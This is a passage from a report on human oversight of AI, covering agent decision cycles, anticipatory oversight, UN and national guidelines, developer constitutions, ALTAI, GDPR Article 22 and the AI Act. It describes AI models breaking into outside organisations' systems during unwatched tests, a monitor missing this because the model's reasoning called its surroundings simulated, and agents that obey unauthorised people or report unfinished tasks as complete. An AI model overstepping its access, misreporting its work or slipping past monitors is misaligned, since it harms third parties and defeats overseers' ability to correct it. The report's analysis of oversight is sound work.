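Companies that sell AI systems sometimes use "control" to mean something much narrower than command. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by the American research institute Data & Society, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a version of ChatGPT that can act on the web. OpenAI told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it or take over the browser. These features let users approve or stop particular actions, but they don't give users command in the guidelines' sense, since an individual user cannot assess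 the product's wider effects or change how it works for everyone else. Data & Society also doubts that users have even this narrower control, because overseeing an AI agent is neither easy nor natural.

### What counts as a decision cycle for an AI agent

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and running programs. The three arrangements fit agents less well than they fit the benefits tool, where each claim leads to one recommendation, which is clearly a decision cycle.

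A single car can have several decision cycles at once. Baum and Laux imagine one that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, though someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

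An agent has far more possible cycles. Suppose the welfare agency replaces its tool with an agent that handles a claim from start to finish. It looks up tax records, requests bank statements, writes to an employer, calculates the payment and drafts the letter, in about 40 actions per claim. At 10,000 claims a month, that makes 400,000 actions. If caseworkers spent 30 seconds approving each one, they would need about 3,330 hours a month, twice as long as giving every claim a ten-minute review.

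The agency could define the whole claim as one decision cycle and have a caseworker approve the result. This is much cheaper, but the approval comes too late for some actions. If the agent has already written to an employer, revealing that an employee is claiming benefits, the caseworker cannot undo that disclosure by rejecting the claim.

A compromise is to require approval only for actions that matter, as OpenAI does. Laurynas Adomaitis of RISE, a Swedish research institute, similarly argues that people should be able to enter the process at the right level and time, without having to approve every small step. He warns that agents that only speed up the work may create more output, more decisions and more oversight work for people. But someone has to decide in advance which actions matter, and an action that looks trivial may matter a great deal in combination with others.

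That last difficulty is central to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). Its main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence by sorting messages, drafting routine replies, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so the researcher would gain little from it if she had to approve each one.

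Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a topic that seemed marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. The researcher cares a great deal about supervising her students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues, each with a plausible reason to see it. Together, these messages circulate confidential work far more widely than she would have allowed.

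Reviewing patterns afterwards would reveal both problems, but only after the students had missed their meetings and the manuscript was out. Baum and colleagues conclude that neither form of review is enough for agents, because checking each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and checking the pattern comes too late to prevent harm that builds up gradually.

### Anticipatory oversight

They propose moving much of the human work to before the agent acts. The principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, writes a "normative agenda", a structured statement of the conditions under which the agent may work, and improves it in repeated rounds. Each round has three phases.

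1. Specification. The principal sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh where no rule settles the matter, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. The researcher might write that the agent may decline requests from journalists, may not send out unpublished work, should give weight to her duty to her students, and must ask her before it refuses the same student twice.
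2. Runtime. The agent works within the agenda, and three kinds of mechanism are meant to keep it there. Training can make the agent responsive to the agenda. Restrictions within its decision process can block certain actions whatever the agent's tendencies. Restrictions outside it, such as limited network access or a monitor that triggers an alarm, provide a further barrier.
3. Inspection. The principal reads the record of what the agent did and compares it with the agenda. She may discover a commitment that she had never written down, such as the priority of students over journalists. She then revises the agenda for the next round.

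The rounds can vary in length. The researcher might answer a question from the agent within minutes, look through its work each evening, and rewrite the agenda when she takes on a new post.

Humans still intervene during the work, but the agenda determines when. This partly solves the problem of deciding which actions need approval, because the principal can refine the conditions for a handover as she learns where the agent goes wrong.

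The idea has precedents in work on automation and management. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of automated machines into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring becomes harder, and more of the useful human work happens before and after the operation. A good manager likewise sets goals beforehand and assesses results afterwards, without watching an employee all day. But an employee learns what the organisation cares about from training, conversation and co-workers. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can count on an AI agent to learn it this way, so the principal has to make it explicit.

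The software therefore has to meet three requirements. The agenda must express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. For example, the researcher normally lets the agent turn journalists away, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. The records must be correct as well as short and readable enough for the principal to compare them with the agenda. Her revisions must also reach the agent quickly and reliably, without a complete retraining each time.

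Baum and colleagues also hold the principal answerable for harm within her area of responsibility, even if she did nothing wrong. Answerable here means that she owes the people affected an explanation, not that she deserves blame. She may also be blamed if her agenda was careless. If the agenda was sound but the software failed to apply it, the provider has to answer as well. This is fairer than blaming whichever employee was nearest the system, because the principal had an opportunity to take precautions. It could still be unfair if an employer imposed the agent and most of the agenda on her, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators often restrict what a principal can write in the agenda.

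Under the proposal, an organisation could still write an agenda, hold regular inspections and keep careful records without changing anything the agent does, which would create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues think their requirements make such a pretence easier to recognise, but not impossible. A principal also has to read records regularly, notice what is missing and revise the agenda, and will fail without time or good tools, even if the software is excellent. People harmed by the agent's actions, such as the neglected students, need a recognised right to object and the means to use it, and software cannot supply these.

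The framework covers one person who supervises one or more agents. It would need further work to cover agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, or an institutional principal. It therefore does not yet cover the welfare agency or most of the organisations the EU guidelines address. An agency could write an agenda, but the director, lawyers and caseworkers might want different things from it, and it is unclear who would answer for the result.

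Current technology also does not seem to meet the demands on the software. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including obeying people with no authority over them and reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They argue that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires these conditions and nobody can yet meet them, organisations should postpone using it. Supporters of faster adoption could reply that the agent should be compared with the human or older software it would replace, which may also be hard to oversee. That reply is stronger for routine correspondence than for decisions about people's income.

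### Supervision of long runs in practice

Several incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how these problems arise outside philosophical examples. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a further assessment that September. The tests were meant to run in a closed simulation, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

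Each run involved roughly ten to 34 hours of active work, and no human took a turn between the model's actions. Nobody was in the loop or, in practice, on it. The earliest of the three incidents reported in July happened in April, and the fourth, from January, came to light in August. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

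The instructions were also a poor form of advance control. An agenda written in advance is limited by what its author knows about the conditions in which the agent will work, and these instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. They also set no limits on where it could search for the information it had to find. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the specification lacked a boundary and the inspection came months late.

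The search for further incidents covered far more records than people could read. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, selected 9.2 million for closer examination and had a Claude model review those. At ten minutes per record, human reviewers would have needed about 1.5 million hours. The people responsible were therefore overseeing an automated reviewer and had to consider its mistakes as well. An earlier automated search had missed the records containing the fourth incident.

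Anthropic then tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July report. One monitor that reads records afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the most serious case. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

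Another safeguard, from Anthropic's programming product, checks each action before the agent carries it out. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user what to do, which is a working example of a rule for handing over to a human. The safeguard would have refused 66% of the actions in one incident and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third. Anthropic suggests that the third incident looked unusually like a normal security exercise, which the safeguard was instructed not to block.

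Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These monitors reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's own checks, but the company already knew what to look for. The original runs also lacked the protections that accompany its public products, so they do not indicate how often such things happen in ordinary use. They do show that a serious fault can continue for many hours, and remain unknown for months, when supervision consists of records that somebody might read later. Automated monitoring may also become less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

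## What guidelines outside the EU require

Guidelines from outside the EU also call for human control, but the term covers different requirements. A guideline may require that a person review a decision, that people can refuse to deal with an AI system, or that somebody can shut the system down. It may require only that a person or organisation be responsible for the results, or that the public can examine them. Meeting one of these requirements does not meet the others. For example, if a welfare agency names its director as the person responsible for an AI benefits tool, that does not give claimants anyone to review their cases.

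### What the surveys counted

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020), a Harvard study of 36 sets of AI principles, found the theme "Human Control of Technology" in 69% of them. It divided the theme into human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of such decisions, and a general category for documents that called for human control in other or vaguer terms. A document could therefore count towards the 69% whether it gave people a right to have a decision reviewed or only declared that humans should stay in charge.

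Fjeld and colleagues were cautious about what this agreement meant. AI Myths quotes their view that principles alone are unlikely to be more than "gently persuasive", and that the effect of principles depends on the laws, policies and everyday routines around them. The site also points out that two companies can commit to fairness and mean incompatible things by it. Commitments to human control can be incompatible in the same way.

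Several of the most important texts are newer than both surveys. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. This text has the widest formal support. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the resolution, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

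The UN human rights office published a report on 18 June 2026 that, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, sets out states' obligations over the whole life of an AI system. The report centres on human rights due diligence, which means systematically looking for risks to people's rights, preventing them and remedying any harm. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* adds that these obligations apply when a state buys or sells a system. A welfare ministry that bought its tool from a private company would therefore still have to meet them.

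In 2025, a UN working group on business and human rights observed that states were increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding legislation, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

### Five texts and their addressees

The Asilomar AI Principles are the oldest of the five texts in the table below. They came out of a January 2017 conference in California held by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. A Chinese government expert committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021, two months before UNESCO's text. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, deals specifically with AI agents.

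| Text | What it demands | Who should act | For whose benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | People choose whether and how to delegate decisions | Nobody in particular | Humanity in general |
| OECD | Ways to override, repair or safely retire a harmful system | Those who develop, deploy or operate AI | People the system may harm |
| UNESCO | Review, a final human decision in grave cases, human responsibility and public oversight | Member states first, then everyone involved in the system | Affected individuals and society |
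| China | Freedom to refuse or leave an AI service, a power to suspend the system, and human responsibility | Those who manage, develop, supply or use AI | "Humans", without further distinction |
| Singapore | Human approval at chosen checkpoints and clear responsibilities | Organisations that deploy agents | Users and others the agents affect |

None of the five is binding in itself. UNESCO's member states agreed to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures where necessary. A claimant therefore cannot rely on it against the welfare agency unless the state has made the relevant part law. The Recommendation also gives ethical guidance directly to companies and other organisations, but relies on governments to make them follow it.

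### Reviewing a decision and refusing the system

UNESCO has the most precise provision on review, though it appears under transparency rather than human oversight. UNESCO says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff who is "able to review and correct the decision". The OECD says people harmed by a system's output should have enough information to challenge it but, like the EU guidelines, does not promise them a human reviewer.

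The reviewer's power to correct the decision matters because an official who could only forward a complaint would be of little use to a claimant. But UNESCO sets no deadline for an answer and does not require payments to continue in the meantime, so the agency could comply and still leave the claimant without money for months.

Some guidelines also protect people's freedom to refuse an AI system altogether, and the Chinese norms go furthest. Under these norms, people should be free to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides and to leave an interaction with AI at any time. UNESCO comes close in its passage on diversity, which lists the "optional use of AI systems" among the choices that nobody should restrict. Its preamble also recognises that some people do not wish to take part in every technological development.

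An opt-out is only useful if people can get the service another way. Suppose 5% of the agency's 10,000 monthly claimants refuse the tool, and a caseworker needs 40 minutes to process a claim without it. Those 500 claims would take about 333 extra hours a month, or two full-time caseworkers. If the agency instead assigned only one caseworker and let a queue build up, refusing the tool might mean waiting several months, which few people who depend on the money could manage.

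The Chinese wording is easier to apply to a consumer service than to a public authority. Someone who dislikes a shop's chatbot can buy elsewhere, but a benefits claimant does not accept a service from the agency's tool in the same sense, and may not know that the agency uses one. The right to refuse protects people much more if it covers decisions about them as well as conversations with them.

### The power to stop

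In its 2024 revision, the OECD added a rule that AI systems should have mechanisms, where appropriate, to override, repair or decommission them safely if they risk causing undue harm or behave in an undesired way. A caseworker overrides the benefits tool by restoring one payment, the software company repairs it by correcting how it counts bonuses, and the agency decommissions it by going back to another method for good.

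These powers belong to different people, so a single button would not satisfy the rule. The word "safely" also means that an agency retiring its tool needs enough staff to keep paying benefits afterwards. The OECD places the rule under robustness, security and safety, which suits its purpose of ensuring that somebody can prevent damage, whether or not the system threatens anyone's autonomy. In the same revision, the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the phrase the EU's expert group had used.

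The Chinese norms state the power to stop more absolutely. Humans have the right to suspend an AI system at any time, even if it has not caused harm, and AI must always remain under human control. But the norms do not specify which humans hold this right. Read literally, they would let any one of the 10,000 claimants halt the tool for all the others. A sensible reading gives individuals the right to leave and the operator the power to suspend, but it leaves the operator to decide what would justify suspension.

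Singapore's framework is more practical because it addresses organisations that already plan to use agents. It recommends that they limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and decide when a person must approve its next action, for example before actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting data. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking regularly whether human oversight still works. The older texts largely leave out such checks.

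Checkpoints greatly reduce the work of oversight, though perhaps by less than an organisation might hope. The welfare agency's hypothetical agent takes about 40 actions per claim. If only two of them need approval, such as writing to an employer and stopping a payment, caseworkers have 20,000 approvals a month instead of 400,000. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. If caseworkers need five minutes to check each file properly, the approvals take about 1,670 hours, as much as reviewing every claim for ten minutes. The agency would still have to choose between fewer checkpoints, more staff and quicker approvals.

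### Final responsibility and decisions about life and death

Under the Asilomar principle on human control, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. This resembles human command in the EU guidelines. But because the principle does not specify who should make the choice, it offers little protection against a bad one. A director who hands all benefit decisions to an AI tool meets the principle, because a human chose both the delegation and the objective, even if no claimant would have agreed to it.

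UNESCO similarly accepts that people may sometimes give up control "in limited contexts" because an AI system does the work better, but says the system can never take over ultimate human responsibility and accountability. Member states should ensure that legal and ethical responsibility can be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity at every stage of the system's life. The reference to existing entities rules out a new legal status for the AI system that would let its owner avoid liability.

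Responsibility in this sense doesn't require anyone to watch the system. An agency could run its tool without caseworkers and satisfy the rule by accepting liability for every mistake. That would help a claimant who could prove a mistake and wait for compensation, but it wouldn't prevent a missed rent payment. UNESCO also wants responsibility to match each party's role, and its definition of "AI actors" is broad enough to include end-users. A caseworker could therefore share responsibility with the agency and the software company, though tying responsibility to roles should keep the caseworker's share small where they had no real influence.

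UNESCO demands more when a decision may involve life and death, or when its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. In these cases, "final human determination should apply". The wording in the section on oversight is slightly weaker. Life and death decisions should not "as a rule" pass to AI systems, which leaves room for exceptions such as a car's automatic emergency brake.

Many decisions outside hospitals and warfare are also hard to reverse. A family that loses its home because the welfare agency stopped a benefit cannot easily get the home back, even though the agency can restore the benefit with a few keystrokes. The tool may stop payments by itself if the agency considers only its own records, but once the likely consequences are considered, a person has to make the final decision, at least for claimants without savings.

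UNESCO rejects the use of AI systems for mass surveillance and social scoring (the general rating of people by their behaviour). Adding a human reviewer to such a system would not remove that objection.

### Public oversight

Of the five, only UNESCO includes the public in human oversight. It writes that oversight refers "not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". This sentence follows directly from the duty of member states to keep responsibility traceable, which suggests that the public needs to know who is responsible for a system before it can hold anyone to account.

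Other parts of the Recommendation indicate what public oversight could involve, although the passage does not establish a public body or explain what one would do. UNESCO wants enough transparency for public scrutiny, which it expects to reduce corruption and discrimination. Where a system seriously threatens human rights, transparency may include sharing the system's code or data. UNESCO also asks for audits, impact assessments, protection for whistleblowers and the participation of marginalised groups in governing AI.

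For the benefits tool, UNESCO's public oversight could mean publishing how many payments the tool stops in each region, letting an independent auditor test it, and consulting claimants' organisations before changing a threshold. A caseworker who approves single claims can do none of these things. But because the text says "as appropriate", a government can decide that a particular system needs no public oversight, and governments use such systems themselves. The provision is still relevant to the dispute over whether guidelines neglect collective goods, since it treats oversight as more than a service to individuals.

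International human rights law developed mainly to regulate states, as the legal scholar Shany explains in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), and applying it to technology companies remains a major challenge. Some leading AI companies have only very general human rights policies and tend not to offer independent complaints procedures. Shany also finds that most international documents on AI are either very abstract or highly technical, with little in between. As a remedy, he proposes an international bill of rights for AI, which would begin as soft law.

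### The Human Rights Council's resolution of 2026

The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on 6 October 2026 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution solely on AI's effects on human rights. Four earlier resolutions, between 2019 and 2025, dealt with digital technologies more generally. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored Resolution 63/15. According to Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026), Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South led the work and insisted that technical capacity should not remain in the hands of a few. In the earlier years of AI ethics, by contrast, Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from Africa or South America.

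In the preamble, the Council says that human dignity and human agency should remain central to AI, and calls for "meaningful human oversight" alongside transparency, accountability and effective remedies. The word "meaningful" suggests that merely approving results is not enough, but the phrase alone does not specify how much knowledge, time or authority the overseer needs.

A Swiss news agency gave a much stronger account. Its report, carried in French in La Télé's *IA* (2026), states that a human must check (*contrôler*) every decision in which an AI takes part. Taken literally, this would cover every message a spam filter blocks. But *contrôler* can also mean to supervise or keep under control, and on that reading people could satisfy the requirement by overseeing the system without checking each decision.

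The preamble of a UN resolution explains its background and aims, while the operative paragraphs contain what the Council asks for. There, the Council affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules. Council resolutions carry political weight but, unlike treaties, do not bind states. The resolution therefore gives the welfare agency's government a reason to require oversight, but gives a claimant no new right against the agency.

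Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcome the resolution's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights, but regret that it does not sufficiently address surveillance or the freedoms of assembly and association. Human review would not solve that problem, because people might stay away from a demonstration with a facial recognition camera even if a police officer carefully checked every match.

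According to La Télé, the Council will discuss AI again in June 2027, and the UN human rights office is to report within a year.

### Documents that ask the model to accept oversight

AI developers have also begun to publish documents describing how they want their own models to behave. The parts on human oversight apply to the model as well as to the people around it.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution gives very high priority to being "broadly safe", which means that Claude should not undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. Claude should not deceive the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, try to escape monitoring, or resist retraining or shutdown. Being broadly safe does not require full obedience, so Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help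 with something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. However, it should not use illegitimate means to prevent people from stopping it.

Anthropic sets this priority because training is imperfect. A model could acquire harmful values without anyone noticing, and its own ethical reasoning would then be a poor safeguard because it might have the same fault. If humans can correct the model, they have another chance to find the fault. This argument is strongest while people lack good ways to verify a model's values, so Anthropic expects to allow models more autonomy as trust grows.

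OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and revised it again in October 2026. Editions from 2025 ranked instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then users' requests. Those editions also told models not to pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown or accumulate resources as goals of their own.

If the welfare agency replaced its tool with an agent built on such a model, the agent might start sending letters with the wrong income figures. Under a duty on the organisation, like those in the OECD or Singaporean texts, the agency needs a supervisor who can notice the letters and halt the agent. The developer's norm applies to the agent itself, which should stop when the supervisor orders it to, without finding a way around the order.

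Human supervision and an agent's compliance can fail independently. A supervisor may press the stop button while the agent continues through another program, or a cooperative agent may send wrong letters for weeks because the agency has dismissed its supervisors. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, no human was following the runs as they happened, so nobody gave the models an order to stop that they could obey or resist.

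The two kinds of norm also need different evidence. An inspector can ask the agency for its staffing plan and a record of past interventions. To find out whether a model accepts correction, the developer has to test it in many situations, and a model that does well in tests may still behave differently in use. If the model fails, the developer can retrain or withdraw it, but the model cannot compensate a claimant. Under UNESCO's rule, responsibility would still lie with people and legal entities.

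A model's acceptance of oversight also doesn't settle who should oversee it. In these documents it is mainly the developer, followed by the businesses and users the developer authorizes. A claimant whose benefit the agent has stopped belongs to none of these groups. The developer writes the norms, trains the model on them and can later change them, so an outside authority that wanted a say would need power over the company. A model that accepts correction may also be corrected in the wrong direction. If the agency ordered its agent to stop paying people entitled to benefits, the agent could refuse to take part, but claimants would need an appeal, a court or a legislature to make the agency change its policy.

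## How the requirement became checklists and law

The expert group's guidelines called for organisations to provide human oversight but contained little to help them judge whether they had done so. The group addressed this with a questionnaire. Data protection law already regulated decisions made without humans, and the EU's AI Act later required human oversight of riskier systems.

### The 2020 assessment list

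The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020 to replace the trial list at the end of the 2019 guidelines. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, and the group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

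An organisation uses ALTAI to assess its own system. The group recommends a mixed team, including developers, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The team should first assess the effects on fundamental rights, and it may then skip questions that do not apply or add its own questions. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the seven requirements.

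The 2019 guidelines referred mainly to "users", but ALTAI's questions on human agency also cover "subjects", people affected by a system they do not use. At the welfare agency, the questions apply to claimants as well as caseworkers. ALTAI asks whether either group could fail to realise that a decision came from an algorithm, whether caseworkers could rely on the tool too much, and whether the agency has a procedure to prevent such over-reliance. Other questions deal with addiction, manipulation and emotional attachment.

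On human oversight, the group asks five things:

1. Is the system self-learning or autonomous, and is a human in the loop, on the loop or in command? The organisation can tick several answers.
2. Have the overseers had specific training in how to exercise oversight?
3. Are there ways to detect and respond to undesirable effects on users or subjects?
4. Is there a "stop button", or another procedure for safely aborting an operation?
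5. Has the organisation taken specific measures because the system is self-learning or autonomous?

The welfare agency could truthfully answer yes to all of these questions and still have poor oversight. The training might be a half-hour video, and the detection mechanism might be an email address for complaints. The director might be the only person allowed to press the stop button, and might rarely be there. No one could tell from the answers how long a caseworker has for each file, how often caseworkers disagree with the tool, or whether they are right when they do. A "no" can be just as uninformative, since a program that only sorts letters into folders hardly needs a stop button.

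The trial list included questions about who the overseer was, and when and with what tools that person could step in. The five final questions no longer cover who the overseer is or when that person can step in. They are quicker to answer, but an organisation could complete them without noticing that it has never put anyone in charge.

### Applying the list to an emergency brake

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks a camera image, and the car brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian. Another program, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the network's training data and prompts the driver to take over.

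The researchers imagined a supplier, Company X, that develops SMIRK for a car manufacturer. Two of them drafted the answers, two others revised the draft with ethical questions in mind, and four from industry checked the result. All had taken part in SMIRK project workshops, so this was a self-assessment, as the expert group intended.

They found most of the list applicable but left out some questions. SMIRK does not converse with anyone, so they dropped the questions about mistaking a machine for a human and about emotional attachment. They also dropped the question about redress, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for the car, and every question on social and environmental well-being, because a single braking system has only marginal and indirect effects on either.

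Other questions applied, but the supplier could not answer them alone. To avoid relying on SMIRK too much, a driver has to know when the system is working within the conditions it was built for. A dashboard light could show this, but a modern car has dozens of such subsystems, and a separate light or sound from each supplier would overwhelm the driver. The manufacturer therefore has to design the display.

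On oversight, Borg and colleagues classified SMIRK as having a human on the loop because it brakes without the driver's approval. It has no procedure for aborting a braking decision once it has begun. They therefore concluded that the developers at Company X most needed training in oversight. Engineers, rather than the driver, oversee the braking, but they see the data only afterwards. In the two simplest versions of SMIRK they do not see it at all, because those versions have no network connection.

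Even in the connected versions, engineers would find some errors much more easily than others. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the record shows that the driver braked and SMIRK did not. If SMIRK brakes needlessly, somebody has to report it, for example by pressing a feedback button. Yet the team considered needless braking the main hazard, because it could cause a rear-end collision, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed.

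The team nevertheless concluded that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI, and that suitable safety and security certificates would largely be enough. ALTAI has no pass mark against which to check that conclusion. The team tested only whether the questions fit one prototype from an imaginary company, so the study doesn't show whether answering them makes a product safer.

Borg and colleagues recommended separate versions of ALTAI for a system's conception, development and operation, versions for particular industries, and a clearer structure with fewer repeated questions. Rewording will not solve another problem in their case, which is that each supplier can reasonably leave the wider effects of automated driving to somebody else. If all of them do, and the manufacturer treats each subsystem separately, no one will assess those effects.

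### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 is the source of the right in the guidelines not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as a decision to stop someone's benefits clearly does.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

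A human can therefore matter before or after the decision. If a caseworker takes part beforehand, the decision may not be "solely" automated, in which case Article 22 does not apply. If nobody takes part and the agency relies on an exception, a human may have to step in afterwards. The legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), call this later involvement a legal backup and doubt that lawmakers have worked out what makes it legitimate. They find the same pattern in EU law on online platforms. A platform must involve qualified staff when users complain about a removed post, which implies that it may automate the removal.

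An organisation could try to evade the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every result and then claiming that a human had decided. The national data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines of 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The person should also consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the automated results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

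Authority and competence are fairly easy to document with a job description and a training certificate. Actual influence is harder to prove because it also depends on how much time a caseworker has for each claim.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

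The Court treated the score itself as the decision mainly to close a gap in protection. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22, even though it knew how the score was calculated and the bank did not.

The ruling makes it less useful to place a human at the last step. A bank employee who has to approve each loan is what Baum and Laux call a gate, but the Court looked at an earlier step and asked how much the result depended on it. Baum and Laux accept that their causal account cannot determine which step counts as the decision in law.

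The same reasoning could apply to the welfare agency. If caseworkers follow 99% of the tool's recommendations to stop a benefit, a claimant could argue that the recommendation is the real decision. However, the case concerned a score from a separate company, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover an agency's own tool. The Court also set no percentage for "strongly". A high rate of agreement might mean that caseworkers defer to the tool, or that the tool is usually right.

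In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. The new version would turn the right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is part of a different package from the 2026 amendment of the AI Act and does not appear to have become law.

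### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability.

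The EU requires much the same through its regulators' guidelines, but the British government put the word "meaningful" into the statute itself. This gives claimants and courts a stronger legal basis, since a judge can depart from guidelines more easily than from an Act. The Act does not define the word or mention time, competence or authority. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser.

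The same Act relaxes the limits on automation. British organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. British organisations therefore often have less to gain from involving a human in the decision, since this often only spares them from providing the safeguards, whereas in the EU it may be necessary for the decision to be lawful.

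### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, connects the 2019 guidelines to binding law. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles and encourages their use in codes of conduct and standards. Schwemer and Koivisto see the recital as a sign that human oversight also serves as a principle for interpreting the law.

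The binding duty is in Article 14 of the AI Act and covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's introductory web page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. Annex III also includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, so the welfare agency's tool would normally be high-risk.

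Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems, with a suitable interface, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider is the software company, which may have no contact with caseworkers.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. It has to work during foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the company can foresee that a busy agency will treat recommendations as final, it must design oversight for that case too.

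Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the benefits tool, the provider could build in a screen that shows the income figure behind each recommendation. It could also specify that the agency must have two caseworkers review any decision to stop a disabled person's benefit.

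Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand and monitor:** they know what the system can and cannot do, and can detect anomalies. A caseworker would know, for example, that the tool sometimes misreads bonuses.
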